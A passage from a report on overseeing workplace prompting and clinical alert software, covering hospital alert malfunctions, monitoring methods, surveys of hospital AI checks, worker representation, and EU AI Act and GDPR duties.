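An average day after the change has 90 reminders, which doesn't trigger the daily alarm. The count will vary, and about two days in five will fall below the limit by chance. But the alarm will often clear the next day, and an analyst could easily attribute it to a quiet ward. The weekly total of 630 is much harder to explain away, because it is about seven standard deviations below normal.

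The weekly check is also better at catching smaller faults. If the change cut the average only to 105 a day, the daily check would raise an alarm in about one week in four, and the weekly check in about three weeks in four. But the weekly check is slower, so a team would sensibly use the daily check for sudden collapses and the weekly one for partial failures.

Real counts are less regular than this. A hospital could average 120 reminders a day by having 140 on weekdays and 70 on Saturdays and Sundays, and then almost every weekend would set off the daily alarm. The team would have to compare each Saturday with previous Saturdays. Even if the counts followed a Poisson distribution exactly, a team that checked 400 such reminders every day would get a false alarm about every three days. The people monitoring for faults can therefore develop alert fatigue too.

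Rare reminders are harder to monitor. If a reminder normally appears twice a week, the lower three-sigma limit on its count stays below zero until the count covers more than a month, so the reminder could disappear for that long without triggering an alarm. A better check is to create an invented patient who should trigger the reminder in a test copy of the system, and run that case every night.

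Counting reminders won't reveal one that was wrong from the start. If the rule never covered one brand of the drug, the normal figure of 120 already leaves those patients out, and the chart will look steady. It will also look steady if a change removes 30 warranted reminders a day and adds 30 unwarranted ones. Finding these faults requires a review of patients' records, like the one that exposed the sepsis model's missed cases.

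### Reminders that stopped for years

Brigham and Women's had a reminder for patients on amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can disturb the thyroid. Once a patient had taken the drug for a year, the software suggested a thyroid test if they hadn't had one in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. The fault went unnoticed until February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear for several test patients while a researcher was demonstrating the software. Staff fixed the fault the next day.

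The fault went unnoticed for more than three years partly because it developed so slowly. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code and still triggered reminders, while new patients wouldn't have triggered any during their first year anyway. After that, the count gradually fell as new patients replaced old ones. A monitoring system that regularly recalculated its baseline from the past few months might also have missed the decline. Wright and colleagues estimate that 9,774 reminders failed to appear, 29 per cent of the number expected.

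They then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and looked for unusual patterns. One reminder, about lead tests for two-year-olds, had been broken for 850 days, although the matching reminders for children aged one, three and four had kept working. Somebody had added conditions about the patient's sex and smoking habits to the rule, apparently by accident. Neither condition specified a value to match, so the rule could never fire.

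Someone had since removed the conditions, again without recording it. Staff were supposed to enter every change in a database, but neither edit was in it. The software's automatic log was also faulty, so the researchers restored old backup tapes to work out what had happened. They estimate that about 177,000 lead reminders never appeared. The number of children affected was probably far lower, because the same reminder could appear several times in one visit. The study didn't establish how many children missed a test.

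People noticed unwanted alerts much faster. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed prompts for a mammogram and a cholesterol test. Many users complained right away, and staff fixed the problem within a few days. In another case, a drug database wrongly indicated that no drugs were antiplatelets, a group that includes aspirin, so doctors got prompts to prescribe these drugs to heart patients already taking them. Users reported this almost immediately too, but the fault lasted 19 days because the technical teams had trouble finding the cause.

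The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, while only six had found any by reviewing performance reports. None was totally confident that their hospital would stop every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative. Since users rarely report an alert that fails to appear, these officers had probably also missed some of these failures at their own hospitals.

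These cases are old, and the hospital has since replaced the software. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports similar patterns across other organisations and record systems, including trouble with changed codes and software upgrades. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine further malfunctions, all caused by rules that mishandled the way a patient takes a drug.

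One of these rules suggested medication for smokers who weren't already taking any to help them quit. It counted varenicline as a quitting medication, which was correct until a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market. The rule's medication list automatically included the new spray, so smokers who used it for their eyes stopped triggering the reminder. Nobody had edited the rule, and the fault may have affected so few patients that the number of reminders barely changed. One of the researchers found it because he happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

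Some of the unwanted alerts in the same study came to light through comments from doctors who overrode them. One doctor, told to monitor a patient's cyclosporine level, wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!" In that form, the drug barely enters the blood. But people still found a missing alert by luck, more than a decade after the amiodarone fault began.

Better statistical methods should help with some of this. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes an earlier comparison of six such methods, all of which identified known malfunctions in four decision-support systems. That is a fairly easy test, since the researchers already knew the malfunctions were there. A hospital would also want to know how many false alarms each method raises in a normal year.

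### Repairing and retiring alerts

In 2020 Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville recruited clinicians to repair its alerts through a programme called Clickbusters. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that, at the start, the hospital had 419 alerts of the kind it reviewed, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Staff accepted 1.5 per cent of them. Even among the 42,982 that interrupted people's work, the rate was only 9.1 per cent.

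Each participant picked one or more alerts and worked through ten steps. They read each alert's rule and history, checked how staff responded, looked at cases where staff had rejected the alert, and reviewed the medical evidence. They then discussed possible changes with the people affected, tested the new version and measured the result. Some participants completed only a review. Specialists made the changes for participants who couldn't edit alerts themselves.

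| | March to May 2020 | June to September 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| Left as they were | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Changed | 13 | 29 | 42 |
| Turned off | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Fewer alerts a week | 49,026 | 22,201 | 71,227 |

The programme cut the number of alerts shown each week by about 15 per cent. McCoy and colleagues adjusted the savings for changes in how often unmodified alerts appeared, to allow for the pandemic and the time of year. More than half of the reduction came from turning off a single alert about managing chronic illness, which had appeared 40,813 times a week. The participant who dealt with it was a primary care doctor without the hospital's certificate in building alerts.

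So a hospital may be able to remove much of the clutter by finding its few worst alerts. The pattern looks similar at Mayo Clinic, where eleven of roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. Further gains take more work once the worst alerts are gone. Vanderbilt's second round had more participants and reviewed almost twice as many alerts as the first, but it prevented fewer than half as many alert appearances.

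The course took modest resources for a large hospital. The organisers spent about 120 hours preparing materials and data, and participants spent from two hours to more than twenty. The best participants won gift cards and a trophy. One prize went to whoever removed the most clicks, which could tempt people to turn off alerts that patients need. The evidence review and the hospital's normal approval process guarded against this, and participants left 32 of the 84 alerts unchanged. McCoy and colleagues measured how often alerts appeared but not what happened to patients, so the results don't show that care became safer.

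Many irritating alerts are also hard to remove. At Mayo, about half of the interruptions came from alerts connected with regulation or compliance. Staff dismissed 86 per cent of the reminders about early discharge planning, but the hospital kept the alert to show that it met a standard. A central team can ask whether a less intrusive message would satisfy the regulator. Vanderbilt replaced a pop-up about children's blood pressure with a marker beside the reading in the patient's record, although the demand to keep that alert may not have come from a regulator.

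A sudden change in how often an alert fires can have causes other than faulty software. In April 2023 one of Mayo's alerts, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match an infection, began firing much more often, mostly at one site. The expert panel wasn't familiar with the alert, and technical staff found no errors in its rule or changes to it. Interviews with clinical staff and managers suggested a better explanation: the hospital had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, the site had unusually complicated patients, and many of its nurses were new. The nurses also thought that checking isolation rules was the infection control team's job.

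The investigators recommended sending the alert silently to infection control staff instead, a solution they couldn't have reached from a dashboard. They also noticed that after an alert launched, it was often unclear who on the clinical side was responsible for keeping it useful. Having a named owner should solve that problem.

### How many hospitals check their predictive models

The best figures on local checks come from the American Hospital Association's annual IT survey. Chang and colleagues report that 71 per cent of US hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems in 2024, up from 66 per cent in 2023. Those that used it gave these answers about checking it:

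| Check in 2024 | At least some models | All or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals checking all or most of their models rose in a single year from 63 to 71 per cent for accuracy and from 44 to 57 per cent for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* gives lower figures for 2023, with 61 per cent of hospitals checking accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent checking bias. These are close to Chang and colleagues' shares for all or most models that year, so the two accounts probably differ mainly in their definition of checking.

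The "didn't know" answers may be the most worrying. The survey usually went to the hospital's chief information officer, or whoever knew most about its IT. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models after launch, any results seem unlikely to reach the people who could act on them.

A hospital that answered "yes" may not have tested the model on its own patients. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the 2024 questions asked about tests on data from the hospital or its health system, so a small hospital could answer yes because its parent group had tested the model on patients in a distant city. That test may be a poor guide to how the model performs at the small hospital, since the sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different sites.

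About half of the hospitals responded, and the figures rely on their own accounts of how diligent they were. The figures also leave out simple rules like the amiodarone reminder, which don't count as predictive AI. The American Hospital Association (2026) is asking about AI again in this year's questionnaire.

Larger hospitals, urban hospitals and those belonging to a group were more likely to check for accuracy and bias, probably in part because they have more money and staff. Smaller employers in other industries may also struggle to make these checks, since they can buy the same prompting software as a large company without having an analyst to monitor it.

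### Holdout groups and staggered roll-outs

A prompt can work as designed and still do no good, so a central team can test its effect by withholding it from a randomly chosen holdout group. Suppose 20 per cent of a call centre's customers ring back within a week when agents get no prompts, and 18 per cent do when agents get them. The team would need about 6,000 calls in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. A centre that takes 10,000 calls a day could collect both groups' calls in little more than a day, but one that takes 100 a day would need about four months.

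If the same agent gets prompts on some calls and not on others, she may learn to slow down on all of them, which would make the prompts look less useful than they are. The central team can avoid this by assigning agents or teams, rather than individual calls, to the holdout group. It then needs more calls to measure the effect, because one agent's calls tend to resemble each other.

Withholding a prompt as a test is harder to justify when the prompt protects someone, since a driver in the group without collision warnings could be injured. For safety prompts, it makes more sense to compare two versions, or to run a new version alongside the old one without showing employees its output until it has been checked.

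If an employer intends to give everyone the software eventually, it can start with some teams and add others month by month. It can then compare teams that already have the prompts with teams still waiting. A busy Christmas affects both groups, so it doesn't distort the comparison as it could in the before-and-after study of the call centre that replaced its supervisors. The order should be random, because if the keenest managers go first, their teams may do better for other reasons.

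In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents during the staggered roll-out of AI software. The software followed agents' text chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the software resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

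This is good evidence that prompts can help, and the setting is much closer to ordinary office work than a hospital is. It also shows why a central team should split its results by group. An employer that looked only at the overall 15 per cent would have no reason to check whether its best agents would be better off without the suggestions.

But like the study of the call centre that replaced its supervisors, this one measured the benefit of the tool and not the oversight of it. We can't tell from it how quickly the company would have noticed if the suggestions had got worse.

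A central team could test its monitoring by switching off a harmless reminder, perhaps one about an empty form field, without telling the analysts who watch the counts. It could then measure how many days pass before somebody notices. When the amiodarone reminder stopped working, nobody noticed for more than three years.

### What employers say about their own controls

The widest view of such controls outside hospitals comes from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Researchers surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers, each at a different firm, in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered 15 uses of software, from setting work schedules and giving task instructions to monitoring the tone of calls and punishing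 poor performance.

The table from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* shows the share of managers whose firms used at least one tool of each type.

| | Any tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Four European countries | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

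The figures for European countries ranged from 76 per cent in Italy to 81 per cent in France. More than three-quarters of US managers said their firms used at least ten of the 15 tools. These totals are high partly because the definition is broad enough to include a firm whose software only draws up the weekly rota, so the survey can't show how many workers get prompts during a task. Across all countries, fewer firms used software to punish poor performance (14 per cent) than to reward good performance (23 per cent).

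Sixty per cent of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions, chiefly by giving them more information, speed and freedom to decide. Yet nearly two-thirds of those who used the tools had at least one concern. Twenty-eight per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, 27 per cent said they couldn't follow the tools' logic, and 27 per cent said the tools didn't adequately protect workers' health. US managers were the most likely to report concerns, perhaps because their firms use so many of the tools.

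US managers commonly thought that the software made decisions less biased, whereas European and Japanese managers were more likely to think that it had no effect or increased bias. These are opinions, and a manager who sees only their own team's results has little basis for judging bias across a company.

Nearly 90 per cent of managers said their firm had at least one measure to govern the software. The measures surveyed were risk assessments, regular audits, guidelines, an ethics officer or board, a complaints channel, and consultation with workers or their representatives. Guidelines were the most common, and between 46 and 91 per cent of firms had them, depending on the country.

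The figure is encouraging but easy to overrate, because a firm that wrote two pages of guidelines and forgot them counts the same as one that tests every prompt after each software update. The complaints about accountability are another reason for caution, since a firm can have guidelines without anyone knowing who must act when the software is wrong. The OECD says more research is needed to determine how well these measures work.

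Almost two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers or their representatives. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, objects in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that firms mainly consulted managers. If so, many central teams hear little from the people who receive the prompts.

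## Unions, works councils and consultation

A central team can find and fix a prompt to speed up that appears on the wrong calls. It will rarely ask whether the company should push agents to finish calls sooner, because its job is to make the software do what managers want. A union or works council can dispute an aim such as a four-minute limit on calls, which accuracy checks don't assess. It can also ask what the company wants from the prompts and who may read the log.

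Representatives can raise complaints that an employee might be afraid to raise alone. Cazes, Garnero and colleagues, writing for the OECD, argue that regular talks between workers and managers can't replace elected representatives. Their position gives representatives rights to information and protection against dismissal and retaliation.

### Information, consultation, consent and bargaining

An employer can truthfully say it "involved" its staff in any of four ways, which give them very different amounts of power.

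| | What the employer has to do | If representatives object |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell them what the system does | Nothing has to change |
| Consultation | Hear their views before deciding | The employer can usually go ahead anyway |
| Consent | Get their agreement | The system can't start until they agree or an outside body rules |
| Bargaining | Negotiate terms, as with pay or hours | The result depends on each side's strength |

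European countries differ in what they require of employers. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a working paper for the EU agency Eurofound, compares several national laws. Spanish employers must disclose the parameters and logic of algorithms that affect working conditions. Dutch employers must consult works councils on technological changes, and the councils can appeal against decisions. German employers need the works council's consent for monitoring devices.

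Information alone can be useful. Once agents know that the threshold is 170 words a minute, their union can point out that reading the cancellation terms aloud at a normal speed exceeds it, though the employer doesn't have to take this into account.

Bargaining over these systems is still uncommon. Riso and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which only about 20 per cent of 148 trade union representatives in several European countries said their collective agreements mentioned AI. In France, about 240 of the nearly 285,000 company agreements signed between 2017 and 2024 mentioned it, which is fewer than one in a thousand. Some of the other agreements may cover monitoring without mentioning AI.

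### When representatives can act

Before the company buys a prompting tool, representatives can ask whether it works without storing agents' names. If it doesn't, the company can still choose another product. During setup, they can argue about the threshold, the number of prompts per hour and what supervisors see. At launch, they can ask for a trial at a few sites, with conditions for stopping it. Later, they can collect agents' complaints and press for changes.

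A system gets harder to change as time goes on. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *Algorithmic management*, a presentation for the European Trade Union Institute, points out that key parameters are often fixed "upstream", which limits what anyone can do afterwards. Böckler Impuls (2023), the newsletter of a union-linked German foundation, reports that experts advise managers and staff to agree on goals before a system is introduced and to keep negotiating as it develops. It adds that international companies often bring standard systems into Germany without involving the staff there.

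Late consultation was also a main complaint of the British call-centre representatives, whose employers often asked for their views after deciding to adopt the software. By then the company has signed a contract and perhaps promised savings to its board, so accepting a serious objection is expensive. The commentary in Social Europe argues that inviting workers to comment shortly before installation gives them no meaningful influence. It also calls for bargaining over substantial modifications. This matters for tools that prompt employees, because a vendor's update can change what a tool does long after representatives approved it.

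### How German co-determination works

Germany's Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the works council's agreement before introducing a technical device intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This shared decision-making is called co-determination. The courts read "intended" broadly, so the rule covers any system that an employer could use for monitoring, even if the employer doesn't plan to.

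The call-centre software falls under this rule because it logs whether each agent slowed down. The employer needs consent even if it promises never to look at the log, and even if the prompt follows a fixed rule and uses no AI. A reminder on a shared ward screen that keeps no record of who saw it might not need consent under this provision. The works council would still have broader rights to information. According to the INCODING project's *Case studies report* (2023), these rights apply without restriction to AI systems that automate personnel management.

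None of this helps employees who have no works council. German law lets them elect one in all except the smallest workplaces, but many never do.

The two sides usually record what they have settled in a works agreement, which binds the employer. For the pace prompt, it could include terms like these:

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help customers follow explanations, with no target for call length |
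| Data | Speaking rate only, with no estimate of anybody's mood |
| Access | Agents see their own log, and supervisors see team totals |
| Consequences | Dismissed prompts don't count in scores, pay or discipline |
| Changes | A new threshold or type of prompt needs the works council's agreement |
| Checks | Every three months, reviewers judge a random sample of prompts and of calls without prompts |
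| Stopping | The tool goes off if fewer than half of the sampled prompts were warranted |

In the earlier example of 10,000 calls a day, only 14 per cent of prompts were warranted, so under the last term the tool would have been switched off at the first review. Without that term, the works council could have learned the figure but would have had no agreed way to act on it.

Strict limits on data can make some errors harder to find. For example, a central team that sees only team totals can't tell whether the software misjudges certain accents. The agreement could let one analyst compare the software's judgments across accents, using information that agents volunteer, and require the analyst to report the result to the works council without naming anyone.

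If the two sides can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and together they choose an impartial chair. If they can't agree on one, the labour court appoints the chair. The chair votes only in a second round, held if the first produces no majority. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement, although a court can overturn it on limited grounds.

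A German works council can't block a system forever. But an employer that starts without an agreement or a ruling risks a court order to stop, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. In a country that requires only consultation, an employer could hear the same objections and still launch the system right away.

A one-time agreement is poorly suited to software that changes every few weeks. Deutsche Telekom and its group works council have made several agreements on digital technology since 2016 (Haipeter et al., 2024). They developed a manifesto on AI, a digital roadmap and "agile" IT agreements.

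### What representatives changed at a logistics company

*Between control and participation* follows negotiations at a German-based logistics company with more than 10,000 employees. The company wanted workers to wear sensors for two weeks so that software could recognise walking, bending and lifting, and engineers could look for bottlenecks. The system measured work and didn't issue prompts, but it could have monitored workers in real time, so the works council faced many of the questions about purpose and data that nudging systems raise.

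The central works council's IT committee first examined the software, with the help of a report that the vendor commissioned from an independent data protection officer. Management and the council then agreed to test the system at four sites if the local works councils consented. After the pilot, they signed an agreement that made participation voluntary and the data anonymous, and banned measurements during breaks and the monitoring of individual performance. Krzywdzinski and his co-researchers credit the negotiations with helping to steer managers towards fixing the work process, for example by shortening walking distances, instead of raising individual targets.

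Workers still had doubts, and repeatedly called themselves "lab rats". They accepted the measurements mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders, not because they understood the purpose. Once the company had its data, engineers and local managers worked out the improvements without the workers. The engineers themselves warned that some measurements are always wrong. The people who had done the lifting could have helped spot those errors, but nobody had negotiated a role for them at that stage.

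The case shows that representatives can remove a harmful use of a system before it starts, but not how often they succeed. The researchers relied on documents, 16 interviews with managers, engineers and data scientists, and a two-day visit during which they talked informally with workers. A works council member might have described the bargaining differently.

### Cases from call centres and the Nordic countries

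Representatives have won similar limits in call centres. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*, by Doellgast and colleagues, compares contact centres at two similar telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway. In both, representatives protected workers' privacy and discretion from remote monitoring and workforce management software. Their sources of power differed, and included co-determination rights, enforcement of data protection law and established cooperation with management. Representatives may therefore be able to get results without a legal right of consent, although Norway's unions are unusually strong.

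The Nordic evidence is broader but more mixed. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Cox and Oosterwijk, 2024), a study for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, brings together case studies of seven sectors in Finland, Sweden and Norway. The research included 47 interviews and found mostly harmful effects. Software put pressure on workers, set them against each other and made decisions harder to challenge.

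In a few places it went much better. Drivers at a Finnish bus depot turned data on fuel-efficient driving into friendly competitions, which they said they enjoyed. One driver compared the system to a co-driver giving feedback. The data helped drivers improve without imposing strict demands on them. In Finnish retail, software drafted a shift plan and employees had a larger say in the final version. A union representative said this gave the company an advantage in keeping staff.

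A Norwegian finance company let union representatives change a tool that regularly asked employees how they felt about work. The representatives removed some questions, added others and reworded questions that people might misunderstand. They also argued that the aim couldn't be "to always have green, green, green" on the dashboard. Staff at another firm reacted very badly to similar software. Rewording confusing questions is probably the clearest example in these cases of representatives making a system more accurate, although nobody measured the improvement.

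Cox and Oosterwijk conclude that technology was better received and worked better wherever workers had a meaningful part in introducing it. Their evidence is a handful of successes described by union-affiliated workers and officials. Companies with good industrial relations may also be more willing to involve staff and more careful about how they use data. The bus depot's success could owe as much to existing trust as to anything its representatives negotiated.

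### An experiment in three German firms

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing the system while keeping the same people. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes one that the OECD ran with workers at three German manufacturing companies. The workers used a simulated algorithmic management system, and the researchers changed its design in ways that affected both productivity and job quality.

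Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the designs and agreed on one that they judged kept the productivity gains and improved the job. For a prompting tool, a similar discussion might lead to fewer messages per hour, or to prompts that an agent could postpone until the customer had finished speaking.

This experiment is useful evidence that the two sides' interests can overlap more than either expects. But productivity and job quality were simulated, and the chosen design was judged by the stakeholders, who had some reason to think well of a compromise they had just negotiated. The experiment didn't follow a deployed system, so it can't show whether the agreed design would have reduced mistakes or strain after six months of real shifts. Milanez recommends repeating it with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

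### Employers' objections

According to Riso and colleagues, BusinessEurope, the main European employers' organisation, supports involving worker representatives in discussions of these tools. But it opposes further binding rules because it thinks that they could hold back innovation and that existing EU law already protects workers.

Consultation takes time and money. The logistics company had to present its plans, wait for a committee to examine the software and run a pilot before it could use the system widely. A German employer also pays for the conciliation committee. For a firm with thirty employees and a cheap reminder tool, the process could cost more than the software.

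Skipping consultation can also cause problems. Engineers in the logistics study said that workers who distrusted the measurements left their sensors off, removed them or deliberately worked more slowly, which ruined the data. On worker representation more generally, CEPR's *Worker representation, worker welfare and firm performance* (2021) suggests that Finnish arrangements, which may work mainly through information and cooperation, don't damage firms' performance. The column also suggests that they don't substantially improve matters for workers, which makes it awkward evidence for unions to use.

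Delay is a more serious objection when a prompt is faulty, because a central team that needs consent for every change might have to leave a misleading safety warning running until the next meeting. A works agreement can solve this by allowing the team to switch off or repair a prompt at once and inform the works council the next day. Proposals for new purposes or uses of data can still wait for the meeting.

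Some employers say they can't disclose how a tool works because the vendor keeps it secret. Riso and colleagues confirm that proprietary, off-the-shelf software often limits what employers can explain or adapt. But representatives mainly need to know the threshold, what data the tool collects, who receives the data and how often the tool is wrong, which seldom requires the source code. An employer that can't answer those questions can't oversee the tool either. German works council members must also keep trade secrets by law, and an independent expert can examine what the vendor won't show anyone else.

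Employee representatives can lack the expertise to assess AI. A Norwegian union representative told researchers that they heard only the company's "sales arguments" and could hardly judge what a product would mean in practice. German law gives works councils access to outside experts when they assess AI. Representatives can also do a good deal without an expert. For example, an experienced agent knows that customers at the airport want quick answers, even without understanding speech recognition.

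Moving the work elsewhere may be a simpler way for a company to avoid negotiation and consultation. The ILO (2025), the UN's labour agency, found in its case studies that negotiations over AI were more effective where employers could not easily leave and where institutions supported collective representation. Call-centre work is fairly easy to outsource, so even well-organised agents may bargain cautiously.

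### Does representation reduce errors or harm?

Surveys link consultation with better results, but these are mostly results as employers and workers perceive them. OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* reports that consultation is associated with better outcomes for workers. According to a summary by Riso and colleagues, employers in the surveyed manufacturing and finance firms were more likely to say that AI had improved performance and working conditions if they had consulted staff or their representatives. Where consultation took place, 60 to 65 per cent said it had led to a tangible result, such as new guidelines or a collective agreement. The most common topic was skills and training, which has little to do with whether a system gives bad instructions.

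An employer that consults its staff may also plan better in general, in which case the planning would explain both the consultation and the good results. Cazes and colleagues note that bad conditions may lead workers to join unions, and that unions may concentrate on the firms with the worst problems. A simple comparison could then instead make representation look useless or even harmful when it was helping.

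None of these studies counted wrong prompts, missed prompts or injuries before and after representatives got involved. The best-supported benefit is that representatives can win limits on what employers do with data. Such limits can prevent harm directly. If managers keep to an agreement not to use a log for discipline, they won't fire an agent over what it records. It is still unknown whether representatives also make prompts more accurate.

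A company that uses the same tool at forty sites could test the effect of union or works council representation by opening negotiations at twenty randomly chosen sites a year before the rest. Reviewers who didn't know which sites had started negotiating would judge a sample of prompts and unprompted calls from each site, and the company would also compare sickness absence and resignations. If agents at the first twenty sites liked the tool better but got just as many wrong prompts as agents at the others, representation would have improved acceptance without improving accuracy.

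## Legal duties, regulators and courts

Works agreements protect only employees with a works council or union, but the law also covers employees without either. Most of that law concerns products, personal data or decisions with serious consequences, and a message such as "Try slowing down" is hard to fit into any of these categories.

### Three tools under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few uses, sets detailed duties for those it classes as high-risk, and leaves most of the rest alone.

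Suppose a call-centre agent has three tools on her screen. The first is a calendar that reminds her of a 2 p.m. team meeting because a colleague entered it. The second nudges her late in her shift because it has learned from her past calls that she tends to rush refund explanations then. The third analyses the tone of her voice, estimates that she is irritated and suggests that she sound warmer.

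| | Calendar reminder | Nudge based on her behaviour | Voice-tone coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the employment entry in Annex III cover it? | No | Probably, and clearly if managers use the results | Probably, where the ban doesn't apply |
| Does the Article 6(3) exemption apply? | Not needed | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Does the Act ban it? | No | Only if it manipulates her and is likely to cause significant harm | Yes, with narrow exceptions |

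Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The Act's introduction excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the calendar doesn't count. The definition doesn't depend on how much damage a fault can do, and it probably also excludes most simple clinical reminders, including the amiodarone reminder that failed for more than three years.

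Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes employment systems intended to make decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of work, to allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If supervisors can see how often the agent follows the nudge, the tool fits that description well. If only the agent sees it and the software keeps no record, the vendor could argue that nobody is evaluating her. Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work*, expects algorithmic management systems to be high-risk in most cases.

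The classification depends on the use the provider intended. But an employer that uses the log from a private coaching tool to rate staff may have turned the tool into a high-risk system. If so, the Act treats the employer as the provider, which has much heavier duties. A manager who exports a coaching log for a disciplinary meeting is unlikely to know that this could give the employer those duties.

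Article 6(3) exempts some tools that Annex III would otherwise cover, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person to assess. Software that only files call recordings by date might qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate or predict things like their behaviour or performance at work. A tool that predicts when a particular agent will rush therefore cannot qualify.

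The ban on manipulation covers only subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A visible suggestion to slow down clearly falls outside the ban. A system that kept exhausted drivers on the road by falsely telling them that all their colleagues had skipped their breaks might fall within it.

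The voice-tone coach is subject to a different ban. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, and give a call centre tracking its employees' anger as an example of a prohibited use.

Under the same guidelines, which don't bind the courts, a call centre may analyse customers' emotions. It may analyse the words of a transcript, because text isn't biometric data. It may even use emotion recognition to train staff, as long as the results don't reach the human resources department or affect anyone's job. The sentiment analysis common in British call centres could therefore be lawful in the EU if it used only the transcript, but unlawful if it also used the agent's voice. An agent can't tell from her screen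 whether it uses her voice, so an inspector would have to examine the software.

### What the Act requires of vendors and employers

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For the nudge, this could mean a screen that shows which words triggered a prompt, a control that lets a supervisor cancel the record, and a switch that turns the tool off.

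Article 26 requires the employer, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to give them the support they need. The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if the system may present a serious risk. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

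These duties match much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. Authority gives a person causal power, and an understandable output gives her some of the knowledge she needs. But the articles leave open whether the agent, her supervisor or someone in a central team should oversee a prompt. They also set no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch, so an employer could appoint a trained supervisor who misses most of them. Green's objection to government oversight policies also applies here.

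None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An EU law adopted in July postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act largely exempts systems already on the market before that date, unless their design changes significantly. Lawyers will probably argue about which of a vendor's frequent updates count as significant.

Adams-Prassl's more basic criticism is that the Act is product-safety law and gives individuals few meaningful rights. A worker who receives a bad prompt may have good reason to complain that the system is defective, but the Act does little to help her get her own record corrected.

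### Why data protection law rarely reaches a prompt

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already applies. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Employers may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

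An advisory prompt usually falls outside all of these rules. The message to slow down is a suggestion, so the agent still makes the decision herself, and the message only annoys her for a few seconds.

The legal position can change once an employer turns an employee's responses to prompts into a score. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a vendor's score of how well employees follow prompts might count as a decision if managers rely on it heavily when they dismiss people, although the court was ruling on credit. Adams-Prassl (2025) thinks in *Should we ban automated decisions?* that the judgment, if anything, added to the confusion about what Article 22 of the GDPR covers.

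An employer can't avoid the article by having someone sign off every result. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities rules out "fabricating human involvement" and requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. If an employee is dismissed for ignoring prompts, that data should arguably include whether the prompts were right.

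The rest of the GDPR applies even when Article 22 doesn't. The agent can ask for a copy of her personal data, which would normally include the log of her prompts, and can ask the employer to correct errors in it. For someone with a wrong record, these rights are of more practical use than a ban on automated decisions.

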